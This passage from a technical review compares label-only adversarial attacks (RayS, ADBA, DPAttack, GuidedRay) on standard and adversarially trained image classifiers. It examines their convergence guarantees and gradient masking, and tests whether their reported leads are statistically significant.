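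RayS dates from 2020, but on robust models it beats BounceAttack and TtBA, which came out four and five years later. The lead is therefore not one of newer attacks over older ones. TtBA falls from 77.5% on the standard CIFAR-10 network to 1.5% on the robust one. The advantage that carries over to robust models comes from searching sign patterns under an l-infinity limit, which RayS already did.

Newer sign-pattern attacks do not all keep their lead on robust models. ADBA leads RayS by 4 points on the standard ImageNet network but by only half a point on the robust one, and it trails RayS by half a point on the robust CIFAR-10 network. However, DPAttack's fixed variant leads ADBA by more on the robust networks than on the standard ones at the same budget (5.5 points versus 2 on ImageNet, and 2.5 versus 1 on CIFAR-10).

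However, adversarial training probably doesn't favour DPAttack. At 1,000 queries, ADBA already succeeds on well over 90% of images on the standard networks, so a better attack can add little to the success rate. A fairer comparison uses a query budget at which ADBA's success rate on the standard network is close to its 45% on the robust one. On ResNet-50 that budget is 100 queries, where ADBA reaches 49.5% and the two DPAttack variants lead it by 12.5 and 16.5 points. On the robust network they still lead, but by 5.5 and 3.5 points, less than half as much.

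Liu and colleagues also varied the attack radius on the robust ImageNet model:

| Attack radius | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed squares | DPAttack, squares chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.05 | 45.0% | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |

DPAttack leads in seven of these eight comparisons and ties in the other. This consistency counts in its favour, although the eight results are not independent if they come from the same images. The lead averages just under 2 points and is largest at the radius used in the main comparison. At 0.03, the only radius here that does not exceed the training radius, the lead is 1 or 2 points.

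### Speed and reach

An attack can also keep its lead by needing fewer queries, as ADBA does against RayS, even though its lead in success rate disappears by 1,000 queries. Half of an attack's successes take no more than its median number of queries. On the robust ImageNet model, ADBA's median is 58, so it had solved about 22% of the images after 58 queries, while RayS took 91 queries to solve the same share. On robust CIFAR-10, both attacks solve about 10% of the images by their medians, which are 101 queries for ADBA and 222 for RayS. Comparing medians is reasonable here because the two attacks end with almost the same success rate.

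On ImageNet, by contrast, DPAttack's lead over ADBA in median queries disappears on the robust network. On the standard ResNet-50, its two variants have medians of 44 and 36 queries, less than half of ADBA's 97. On the robust network, the variant with a fixed square size has a median of 73 and the variant that chooses the size has a median of 90, while ADBA's is 58. Liu and colleagues attribute high query counts elsewhere to DPAttack's success on hard images where its rivals fail. That may account for much of the gap between 58 and 73, since the fixed variant succeeds on 101 images to ADBA's 90 and the extra ones are probably slow. The other variant also spends about 25 queries per image on choosing the square size. Still, DPAttack's main strength on standard networks is a large lead in the first hundred queries, and that lead does not appear in these medians. Liu and colleagues claim "superior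 query efficiency" on robust models. Compared with ADBA, this holds only for the variant that chooses its square size, and only on CIFAR-10, where it has a mean of 205 queries to ADBA's 211 and a median of 83 to 101.

An experiment on the same robust ImageNet network, with a budget of 500 queries, helps explain DPAttack's lead. Liu and colleagues combined several starting patterns with either ADBA's equal blocks or DPAttack's run-following blocks.

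| Starting pattern | ADBA's blocks | Blocks that follow the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| All +1 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Frequency-based | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Coloured squares | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Frequency-based or coloured squares, whichever is closer to the boundary | 37.0% | 50.5% |

ADBA corresponds to the all-ones pattern with equal blocks, and DPAttack to the bottom right-hand entry. With equal blocks, DPAttack's starting patterns make the attack 8 to 16.5 points worse on this network, whereas the frequency-based pattern did not make it worse on the vision transformer. Run-following blocks again do not improve the attack when it starts from the all-ones pattern. Only the combination of DPAttack's starting patterns and run-following blocks beats ADBA. The coloured squares do slightly better here than the frequency-based pattern, and choosing between the two for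 each image adds another 2.5 points.

The success rates for ADBA and DPAttack in this experiment, 45.0% and 50.5%, are identical to those in the main comparison at 1,000 queries. On standard networks, both attacks still improve noticeably between 500 and 1,000 queries. Either both attacks stopped improving on the robust network after 500 queries, or one of the two query budgets is a misprint. If both did stop improving, DPAttack would fool the network on more images than ADBA even at 1,000 queries, rather than only doing so sooner. That would be a stronger result than Liu and colleagues claim. Success rates at 3,000 or 5,000 queries would show whether ADBA eventually catches up.

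### Leads under l2 and in targeted attacks

For the l2 norm, the main evidence comes from Xu and colleagues. They ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet against an adversarially trained model and against a model protected by MIMIR, a newer defence that they describe as state of the art on RobustBench. PARS-OPT and Prior-OPT took their directions from the same surrogate, a ResNet-50 itself adversarially trained at 4/255. They used 1,000 images and counted an attack as successful if the l2 length of the change was below √(0.001n), where n is the number of values in the image. For a 224-by-224 image, this limit is about 12.3, roughly the l2 length of changing every value by 8/255.

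Xu and colleagues plot the results as curves and report that their methods performed best, but they don't state the size of the lead in the text. Their test on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gives some idea of what to expect from a difficult target. Sign-OPT succeeded on only 19.4% of images after 10,000 queries, even though CLIP is not adversarially trained.

| Attack on CLIP | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
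|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 50.1% | 73.4% |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 48.7% | 78.8% |

ARS-OPT differs from Sign-OPT mainly by adding momentum, and PARS-OPT differs from Prior-OPT in the same way. At 2,000 queries, momentum adds one point without surrogates and loses 1.4 points with them. At 10,000 queries, it adds 11.3 points without surrogates and 5.4 with them. Momentum can therefore give a lead on a target that resists the older attack, but only after several thousand queries. That lead would probably not appear in a test with a budget of 1,000 queries, like the one for DPAttack. At both 2,000 and 10,000 queries, surrogates make a much larger difference than momentum.

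DPAttack's own l2 results come only from standard networks, so they don't show whether its lead holds on robust models. Liu and colleagues used three such networks to compare it with several other l2 attacks, including CGBA, which looks for boundary points along a semicircle. On a ResNet-50 at 1,000 queries, both DPAttack variants reached 44.5% and CGBA reached 18.0%.

The latest claim of a lead on robust models concerns targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a photograph of the target class. It alters the photograph at random, by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing the colours, and records whether each pixel value is now higher or lower than in the image being attacked. It tests the resulting pattern of plus and minus signs with a single query. Once a pattern produces the target label, the attack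 uses the block-flipping search from RayS to shorten the distance.

The GuidedRay paper reports tests on two robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s at a radius of 0.03, using 1,000 images. One model had ordinary adversarial training and the other TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The paper doesn't give either model's training radius. On the first model, GuidedRay succeeded on 1.9% of images after 500 queries and 5.7% after 5,000. BounceAttack, the best of the four older attacks at 500 queries, rose from 1.0% to 1.3% over the same range. On the TRADES model, GuidedRay again reached 5.7% at 5,000 queries, while no older attack exceeded 1.3%.

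On an undefended ResNet-50 with the same budget of 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images and BounceAttack on 69.5%. GuidedRay's lead thus falls from 11.5 percentage points to 4.4 against a robust model, but the ratio of its success rate to BounceAttack's rises from 1.2 to more than 4. With ten times as many queries, the older attacks gained almost nothing on the robust models, whereas GuidedRay solved two to three times as many images. This is a clear advantage, although GuidedRay still fails on more than 94% of the images.

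GuidedRay may owe part of this lead to the search it borrowed from RayS, given how far RayS led the slope-based attacks in the DPAttack comparison. RayS appears in the tests on undefended models but not in those on robust ones. The four older attacks tested on robust models are HopSkipJump, BounceAttack, Sign-OPT and Tangent Attack, none of which searches sign patterns.

### Better starting directions

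Newer attacks are often expected to keep their lead because a better starting point should help on any model. Liu and colleagues build DPAttack's frequency-based starting point from the image alone, so it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. They also tried concentrating the noise in the frequencies a particular model was most sensitive to. This helped the attack slightly on that model but made it much worse on others, so they chose the general method. In their view, the poor match between image statistics and colour sensitivity on the robust WideResNet-50 matters little, because all the models they tested are much less sensitive to colour than to brightness.

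They also offer a theorem. Let ρᵢ be the correlation between the starting noise and a stand-in for the model's gradient at pixel value i. Then the expected agreement between the starting signs d and the true gradient signs u is bounded by

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle d,u\rangle\big]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho_i)-\varepsilon_{\text{sur}},$$

where ε_sur is the error from using the stand-in instead of the real gradient. If every ρᵢ were 0.1 and the error were zero, the bound would be about 0.064, meaning that 53% of the signs would be right instead of 50%.

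The theorem assumes that the correlation ρᵢ is positive without explaining why, and nothing in the method makes it positive. DPAttack draws its noise at random without using the model, so any noise pattern is exactly as likely as its opposite, and the expected agreement with the gradient is zero whatever the gradient is. Giving the noise the right strength at each frequency can increase the size of the agreement, but its direction is still as likely to be wrong as right.

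The theorem also compares the frequency-based start with purely random noise, which neither RayS nor ADBA starts from. On the robust network with ADBA's blocks, the frequency-based start beats Gaussian noise by 28.5% to 16.5%, but the all-ones start it replaces, which both older attacks use, reaches 45.0%.

GuidedRay gets its better start more directly, by using a real image of the target class. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Yuan and colleagues found that patterns derived from such images reached the target class 38.7% of the time, compared with 21.5% for patterns from images of other classes. On ImageNet, the figures were 10.1% and 0.5%. The benefit is much smaller in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. With 5,000 queries on standard models, GuidedRay led RayS in these attacks by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by half a point on ImageNet. GuidedRay's lead is therefore weak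 evidence about untargeted attacks, which make up most of the comparisons on robust models.

### Fewer wasted queries

ADBA's query saving should carry over to robust models almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues estimate that ADBA needs about four queries per comparison. This estimate depends only on testing at the median boundary distance, so it holds whether the distances are long or short. If adversarial training doubled every distance, the median would double too. ADBA used fewer queries than RayS on both robust networks, which fits this reasoning.

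But saving queries raises the success rate only if the attack can make good use of them. If flipping ever smaller blocks achieves little on a robust network, a slower attack eventually catches up. RayS's nearly identical success rate at 1,000 queries suggests that this happened.

For DPAttack, Liu and colleagues prove that, after any number of queries, blocks that follow the runs give at least as much expected agreement with the gradient signs as equal blocks. The proof assumes that both searches start from the same pattern, that this pattern is at least slightly correlated with the gradient signs, and that the signs come in coherent blocks. On the robust network, from DPAttack's start, blocks that follow the runs reach 50.5% and equal blocks reach 37.0%, a 13.5-point gap consistent with the theorem. ADBA reaches 45.0% from a different start, so the theorem doesn't cover DPAttack's 5.5-point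 lead over it.

### Convergence guarantees

The guarantees for these attacks differ in what they promise and in what they assume about the boundary distance g or the model's gradient.

| Attack | What is guaranteed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | The search finds a direction where the gradient of g is close to zero | g is smooth |
| Prior-OPT | The estimated gradient has a known expected similarity to the true one | g has a gradient at the current direction, and the nudges are small |
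| ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, idealised | The gap to the best distance shrinks like 1/T² after T steps | g is smooth and convex |
| RayS | The pattern approaches the signs of the gradient | The gradient is bounded, and the errors in choosing blocks are small |
| DPAttack | The start agrees with the gradient signs more than random noise does, and run-following blocks preserve or improve on the agreement reached with equal blocks | The start is correlated with the gradient, whose signs form coherent blocks |

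None of these assumptions refers to adversarial training, and none of the guarantees is specific to robust models. Liu and colleagues point out that ADBA has no convergence guarantee.

Liu and colleagues' result for RayS is meant to show that it approaches the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that uses the signs of the gradient to change every pixel value by the full radius in one step. Approaching FGSM is a modest goal on a robust model, since adversarial training already prepares the network for PGD, a stronger attack. The result also can't explain why one sign-pattern attack should beat another, since they treat it as the common basis for all attacks of this kind.

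The guarantee of Xu and colleagues concerns speed, which is closer to what a lead requires. In the notation used for boundary distance,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(\theta_T)-g(\theta^*)\big)\Big(1+\tfrac{\sqrt{\gamma_0}}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sqrt{\zeta_t}\Big)^2\Big]\le g(\theta_0)-g(\theta^*)+\tfrac{\gamma_0}{2}\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2 .$$

Here θ* is the best direction, γ₀ is a positive constant that the attacker chooses, and ζₜ is larger when the gradient estimate is more accurate. The right-hand side is fixed at the start, so the remaining gap must shrink as the squared factor grows.

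The squared factor grows more slowly for images with more values. For ARS-OPT, √ζₜ equals a/√L, where a is the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients and L measures how sharply the gradient of g can change. Setting γ₀ to L makes the squared factor (1 + aT/2)². With 200 random vectors per step, a is about 0.00085 on an ImageNet image, so the squared factor takes about 2,400 steps to reach 4, or roughly 470,000 queries at 200 per step. On a CIFAR-10 image it takes 48 steps, or nearly 10,000 queries. So even for a smooth and convex g, the proven rate is little help in predicting how ImageNet attacks perform with budgets of 1,000 or 10,000 queries. The leads that Xu and colleagues measured appeared much sooner than this bound guarantees.

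Surrogates improve the figures considerably, even when the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of just 0.1 with the target's. On ImageNet, the formulas of Ma and colleagues then give a combined estimate with a cosine of about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for random vectors alone. In the bound for PARS-OPT, the same surrogate cuts the 2,400 steps to about 660. This reasoning assumes only that the two gradients are similar, regardless of how the target was trained. Whether an attacker can find a similar enough surrogate for a robust target has to be tested by experiment, and it matters more to the lead of PARS-OPT and Prior-OPT over attacks without surrogates than the convergence rate does.

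## The view that adversarial training protects less against label-only attacks than against white-box attacks

Some researchers conclude that adversarial training protects less against label-only attacks than against white-box attacks. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) argue that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary, which makes it easier to search with labels alone. Chen and Gu found that RayS fooled some defended models far more often than the usual white-box attacks did. These results have different causes, although both are sometimes taken as evidence for the same claim.

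### The robustness gain

Rahmati and colleagues define the robustness gain of an attack as

$$\eta=\frac{\ell_2^{\text{robust}}}{\ell_2^{\text{regular}}}.$$

The gain is the l2 length of the change an attack needs to fool an adversarially trained network, divided by the length it needs to fool an ordinary one. A gain of 1 means the training gave no protection against that attack. For an attack with a query budget, the length is what the attack has reached when its queries run out.

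They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. Their white-box attack was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats this until the label changes. Over 1,000 images, DeepFool needed a change of 0.209 on the ordinary network and 3.618 on the robust one, about 17 times as large. They also ran three label-only attacks on 300 images that both networks classified correctly: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, and GeoDA, an attack they had helped develop.

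Rahmati and colleagues plot the label-only gains without giving figures, but they say the gains are generally lower than DeepFool's and rise as the attacker makes more queries. They conclude that the less an attacker knows about a network, the less adversarial training protects it. Even so, each label-only attack needed a larger change on the robust network than on the ordinary one at the same query budget.

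### Why a flatter boundary might help

HopSkipJump and similar attacks estimate the normal at a point on the decision boundary that is often far from the point nearest to the original image. The normal is the same everywhere on a flat boundary, but on a curved one it differs between these two points, so even a perfect estimate sends the attack in a slightly wrong direction. Rahmati and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial training reduces the boundary's curvature, and infer that this training makes the estimates more useful.

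DeepFool provides some support for this. Its median number of steps fell from 4 on the ordinary network to 2 on the robust one, and its maximum fell from 15 to 4. DeepFool repeats its step only because the network isn't linear, so the robust network is probably closer to linear around these images. But DeepFool is a white-box attack, so a more linear network helps both kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker already gets close to the nearest boundary and saves only a few steps, whereas a label-only attacker with few queries might find a noticeably smaller change to the image.

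The number of pixel values limits how much a flatter boundary can help a label-only attack. If a flat boundary lies at distance D, a direction whose cosine with the normal is γ reaches it at distance D/γ. For an estimate from 1,000 queries on an ImageNet image, Ma and colleagues' formula for signed random directions gives a cosine of about 0.065. The attack would end up about 15 times as far away as necessary, or about five times as far with 10,000 queries. Adversarial training can't remove this error by flattening the boundary, because the calculation assumes a flat one. If both networks had flat boundaries, the error would also cancel out of the ratio between them, leaving a gain of 17 for any number of queries. Flatness can therefore lower the gain only if curvature makes the attack worse on the ordinary network.

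The most direct evidence for the argument is a comparison of GeoDA with HopSkipJump. On the ordinary ResNet-50, both attacks found changes of about the same l2 length, but on the adversarially trained one, GeoDA's changes were much smaller for the same number of queries. Rahmati and colleagues attribute this to GeoDA's assumption that the boundary is nearly flat. If they are right, adversarial training gave one label-only attack a lead over another.

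However, GeoDA can also lead on ordinary networks. In Ma and colleagues' tests with 2,000 queries, its mean l2 change on Inception-v4 was 20.1, compared with 44.5 for HopSkipJump. On a vision transformer the figures were 12.9 and 19.4, although HopSkipJump was slightly ahead there by 10,000 queries. Some of GeoDA's lead on the robust ResNet-50 may therefore be unrelated to how that network was trained.

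### Why a small ratio can be misleading

A label-only attack can have a low robustness gain simply because it performs badly on the standard model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nearest boundary is 0.2 away on a standard model and 3.4 away on a robust one, and that an attack overshoots both distances by the same amount.

| Overshoot | Distance on standard model | Distance on robust model | Robustness gain |
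|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal white-box attack) | 0.2 | 3.4 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 1.3 |

In every row, the attacker needs a perturbation 3.2 larger on the robust model than on the standard one. At a radius of 3, the attack succeeds on the standard model in the first three rows and never succeeds on the robust one. Adversarial training makes the least difference at this radius in the last row, where the attack fails on both models. A smaller ratio therefore doesn't mean that the robust model is easier to attack than the standard model, or that it is easier to attack without white-box access than with it.

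Flatness plays no role in the example, because the overshoot is the same on both models. But the example still reproduces both patterns that Rahmati and colleagues describe. The label-only gains are smaller than the white-box gain, and they rise as more queries reduce the overshoot.

The gain should rise somewhat because of how these attacks begin. If an attack starts from another photograph that both networks put in a different class from the original, its initial distance is the same on both, so the gain is exactly 1 before the search begins. If the attack eventually finds the nearest boundary on each network, the gain ends at 17.

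Real attacks start with changes much larger than necessary. On a standard ResNet-101, Ma and colleagues report a mean l2 change of 37.2 for Sign-OPT after 1,000 queries and 4.8 after 10,000. Prior-OPT, using four surrogates, reduced it to 1.6. Sign-OPT's mean change at 1,000 queries was therefore about 23 times as large as necessary, and possibly more.

A better test of the flat-boundary argument would compare an attack's overshoot on the robust and standard networks at the same budget. A smaller overshoot on the robust network would show that adversarial training had made the attack's search easier. Rahmati and colleagues don't report this comparison.

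### Success rates after adversarial training

Success rates within a fixed radius are closer to what an attacker cares about, and they give little support to the idea that adversarial training protects less against label-only attacks. In Chen and Gu's CIFAR-10 tests at a radius of 0.031, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 99.7% on an undefended network to about 12% of the correctly labelled images on an adversarially trained WideResNet, even though it had four times as many queries on the WideResNet. PGD's success rate fell from 100% to about 42%. The two networks had different architectures, but HopSkipJump lost far more than PGD, both in percentage points and in proportion. RayS came much closer to PGD on the WideResNet, with a success rate of about 38%.

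The DPAttack comparison doesn't show the expected benefit of flatness either. A flatter boundary should help HopSkipJump and TtBA, which estimate the boundary's normal, more than it helps RayS. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's success rate against adversarially trained models was 9% of its rate against standard models, compared with 2% for TtBA and 22% for RayS. On ImageNet, it was about half for both HopSkipJump and RayS, and about a tenth for TtBA. These tests used the l-infinity norm, so they don't rule out a benefit in l2.

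Djilani and colleagues ran a larger test, on 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images and SignFlip, the only purely label-only attack tested, on 4.29%. AutoAttack breaks a standard ResNet-50 on essentially every image, so it kept about 44% of its success. SignFlip would have kept as large a share only if its success rate on the standard network was below 10%, but Djilani and colleagues report only that this rate was at or below 40%.

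They also tested models with stronger defences:

| Robust model | AutoAttack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 3.79% |
| ConvNeXt-L, stronger training | 25.95% | 1.42% |
| Swin-L, stronger training | 25.98% | 1.65% |

AutoAttack's success rate falls by about half from ResNet-18 to ConvNeXt-L, and SignFlip's falls by more than two thirds. But from Swin-B to the larger Swin-L, AutoAttack's rate falls from 27.14% to 25.98% while SignFlip's rises from 1.28% to 1.65%.

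Neither of these later papers measured the robustness gain, and a weak attack can lose most of its successes within a small radius even if its average distance hardly changes. So the low gains that Rahmati and colleagues observed may well be real. However, the later success rates contradict the practical conclusion that a robust model is less protected when the attacker sees only labels.

### RayS as a check for false robustness

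*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the term gradient masking for the effect of a defence that damages the gradients but leaves the decision boundary roughly where it was. Robust accuracy measured with a white-box attack is then high, even though nearby adversarial examples still exist. The paper suggests that early versions of adversarial training may have had this effect.

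Chen and Gu ran RayS on five defended WideResNets for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 random test images, a radius of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. Two of the models were trained with well-established methods, adversarial training and TRADES. The other three were trained with newer variants of adversarial training whose developers claimed better results.

For comparison, they ran PGD in its usual form, which raises the cross-entropy loss, and a version they call CW, which tries to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one. The table gives the accuracy remaining after 100 steps of each white-box attack and after RayS.

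| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD | CW | RayS | Average boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 0.040 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% | 0.029 |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% | 0.030 |
| Adversarial Interpolation Training | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% | 0.031 |

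On Adversarial Interpolation Training, RayS reduced accuracy to 28 points below the PGD figure. Even HopSkipJump, which did poorly on the established models, reduced it to 70.5%, also below the PGD figure. The three newer models appeared more robust than adversarial training and TRADES under PGD, but less robust under RayS. They still classified more than 40% of images correctly under RayS, so they had some robustness, but much less than the PGD results suggested.

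The last column is a measure that Chen and Gu introduced, the average l-infinity distance from the test images to the nearest boundary the attack finds. Unlike robust accuracy, it doesn't depend on a chosen radius, so it also reflects how far beyond the radius the boundary lies. But it varies with the attack, and on the adversarially trained model it was 0.038 with RayS, 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.202 with Sign-OPT. The true average distance is at most the smallest of these, so the measure overestimates robustness whenever the attack misses a closer boundary.

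Damaged gradients may not fully explain the results on the three newer models. Two score-based attacks, SignHunter and Square Attack, left Adversarial Interpolation Training with 73.6% and 69.0% accuracy, so both were much less successful than RayS. Chen and Gu noticed that attacks with the same loss function tended to get similar results. SignHunter uses the cross-entropy loss, like PGD, while Square Attack uses the same loss as CW. Chen and Gu suggest that the losses themselves were poorly suited to guiding the attacks.

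Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct class. Suppose a model gives the correct class 40% for each of two altered images. For the first, a single wrong class has 39%, and for the second, the remaining 60% is spread evenly over nine wrong classes. The loss is the same for both, but the first image is much closer to being misclassified. RayS avoids this problem by comparing distances to the decision boundary.

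### Where white-box attacks remain stronger

The best white-box attack reduced accuracy further than RayS did on the models from adversarial training and TRADES, by 3.4 and 2.0 points respectively. Chen and Gu call white-box attacks "still the strongest" on these two models in their paper. In the documentation for their code, they add that accuracy under RayS may be higher than the reported white-box figure on truly robust models because RayS uses only labels. They refer readers to AutoAttack for the best current estimates.

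Their ranking of 16 CIFAR-10 models, tested on all 10,000 test images, illustrates this. Accuracy under RayS was 0.2 to 5.8 points higher than the reported figure for 12 of the models and lower for the other four. Three of those four were the newer models from the original test, which scored 13 to 22 points below their reported figures. The fourth, MART, had a reported accuracy of 65.0% and scored 62.2% under RayS. Its average boundary distance was still the fourth largest in the ranking, so its robustness was real, though the reported accuracy slightly overstated it.

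Like any attack, RayS gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can disprove a claim of robustness but can't confirm one. A white-box attacker can also run RayS, so the gap on the three newer models shows that PGD and CW underestimated what a white-box attacker can achieve, not that adversarial training protects less against label-only attacks.

Gradient masking remains a problem in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports it on a ResNet-20 when PGD and two related attacks used the cross-entropy loss. At a radius of 255/255, an attacker may replace the entire image, so accuracy should fall to 0%, but one of the attacks left it at 16%. This test takes little compute and can detect a failing attack without using a label-only one. The paper's remedy was to refine a white-box attack, which fits Chen and Gu's view that the choice of loss matters.

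Many researchers now rely on AutoAttack to catch masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) says masking probably didn't inflate its results, because AutoAttack's varied attacks include Square Attack. But in Chen and Gu's test, Adversarial Interpolation Training's accuracy was 22 points higher under Square Attack alone than under RayS. A label-only attack can still be a useful extra check when a new defence might distort the model's scores as well as its gradients. It needn't use the full 40,000 queries, since Chen and Gu's results changed little after about 10,000 iterations.

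## Whether gaps of a few points exceed chance

DPAttack's two-point lead over RayS on the robust CIFAR-10 network comes from four of the 200 images that Liu and colleagues tested. A different 200 images might have given a larger lead or none.

### From percentages to images

If an attack breaks k of n images, its observed success rate is p̂ = k/n. A 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for its success rate over all images of the same kind:

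$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

Over many repeated samples, about 95% of Wilson intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler formula, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when the rate is near zero. TtBA broke three of the 200 CIFAR-10 images, for which the simpler formula gives an interval from −0.2% to 3.2% and the Wilson formula gives one from 0.5% to 4.3%.

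| Attack | Robust CIFAR-10, images broken | 95% interval | Robust ImageNet, images broken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 41 | 15.5–26.6% | 89 | 37.8–51.4% |
| ADBA | 40 | 15.0–26.1% | 90 | 38.3–51.9% |
| DPAttack, fixed squares | 45 | 17.3–28.8% | 101 | 43.6–57.4% |
| DPAttack, squares chosen per image | 42 | 15.9–27.2% | 97 | 41.7–55.4% |

The intervals are 11 to 14 points wide and overlap heavily. RayS breaks one more image than ADBA on one network and one fewer on the other, so each breaks 130 of the 400 images overall. Liu and colleagues write that ADBA shows limited improvement over RayS on ImageNet and "even degradation" on CIFAR-10, but a one-image difference is not evidence for either claim.

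### Comparing attacks image by image

A gap between two attacks can be statistically significant even when their confidence intervals overlap. Almost any attack succeeds on images very close to the decision boundary, and no attack succeeds on certain others. A sample with many hard images therefore lowers both success rates but may leave the gap almost unchanged. Separate intervals don't account for this shared variation, whereas a paired test does, because it compares the two attacks on each image.

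The usual paired test for successes and failures is McNemar's. Images that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, say nothing about which attack is better, so the test sets them aside. That leaves the discordant images. Let b be the number that only the newer attack breaks and c the number that only the older one breaks, so the lead is b − c images. If the attacks were equally good, each discordant image would be like a coin toss. The exact test calculates how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. When b is larger than c,

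$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

By convention, researchers call a gap significant if p is below 0.05.

On CIFAR-10, the p-value for DPAttack's four-image lead over RayS is lowest if DPAttack breaks all 41 images that RayS breaks, plus four more. Then b is 4, c is 0 and p is 0.125. For every image that only RayS breaks, there must be another that only DPAttack breaks to keep the gap at four, and each such pair raises p. For the five-image gap over ADBA, p is at least 0.0625. So neither CIFAR-10 gap can reach the 5% level, whatever the per-image results. The smallest gap that can is six images, or 3 points at this sample size, and only if all the discordant images favour the same attack (p = 0.031).

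On ImageNet, DPAttack breaks 11 more images than ADBA and 12 more than RayS. Whether these gaps are statistically significant depends on how many images only the older attack breaks, which can't be calculated from the success rates.

| Images only the older attack breaks | p, CIFAR-10, 4 ahead of RayS | p, ImageNet, 11 ahead of ADBA | p, ImageNet, 12 ahead of RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
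| 5 | 0.42 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.071 | 0.0501 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

DPAttack's lead over RayS is significant at the 5% level only if at most 30 images are broken by only one of the two attacks, which means DPAttack must break at least 80 of the 89 images that RayS breaks. For its lead over ADBA, the limit is 25 such images, so DPAttack must break at least 83 of the 90 that ADBA breaks.

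Such a large overlap is possible, since all three attacks search sign patterns, but it is far from certain. DPAttack starts from a different pattern, and ADBA's search lost 16.5 points with the frequency-based start, so the outcome changed for at least 33 images. Liu and colleagues say that their code, data and model weights are in a public archive. A rerun that records the outcome for each image would show how many are discordant.

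Sometimes the totals alone show that a gap exceeds chance, because the number of images only the older attack breaks can't exceed the total it breaks. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump broke nine images and ADBA, the weakest of the sign-pattern attacks, broke 40. Even if no image were broken by both, p would be about 0.00001. Chance therefore doesn't explain the gap between sign-pattern attacks and those that estimate the slope of the boundary. The same reasoning applies to DPAttack's 32.5-point lead over ADBA on the standard ResNet-50 at 50 queries, where p is below one in a million however many images both attacks broke.

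GuidedRay's lead in targeted attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also passes this test at 5,000 queries, where GuidedRay broke 57 of 1,000 images and BounceAttack broke 13. At 500 queries they broke 19 and 10, and that gap is significant at the 5% level only if BounceAttack broke no more than four images that GuidedRay did not.

Even a one-point lead can be significant when both attacks succeed on nearly every image, because they can disagree on only a few. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on a standard Inception-v3, where ADBA succeeded on 99.8% and RayS on 98.8%. ADBA failed on only two images, so RayS alone succeeded on at most two, and p is at most 0.013. When success rates are near 50%, as on the robust ImageNet network, the attacks can disagree on many images, so a lead of 5.5 points on 200 images may not be significant.

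A gap that fails the test may still be real. If 12 of the 200 CIFAR-10 images were discordant, eight in favour of DPAttack and four in favour of RayS, an approximate 95% interval for DPAttack's lead would run from −1.4 to 5.4 points. DPAttack could be slightly worse than RayS, or it could lead by more than twice the reported gap.

### How many images a two-point lead needs

Researchers often plan a test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the lead is real. Suppose the true success rates are p₁ = 20% and p₂ = 22%. If each attack runs on its own sample, the number of images needed for each attack is about

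$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 6{,}500 .$$

If both attacks run on the same images, the number depends on the discordant share ψ and the lead δ:

$$n\approx\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

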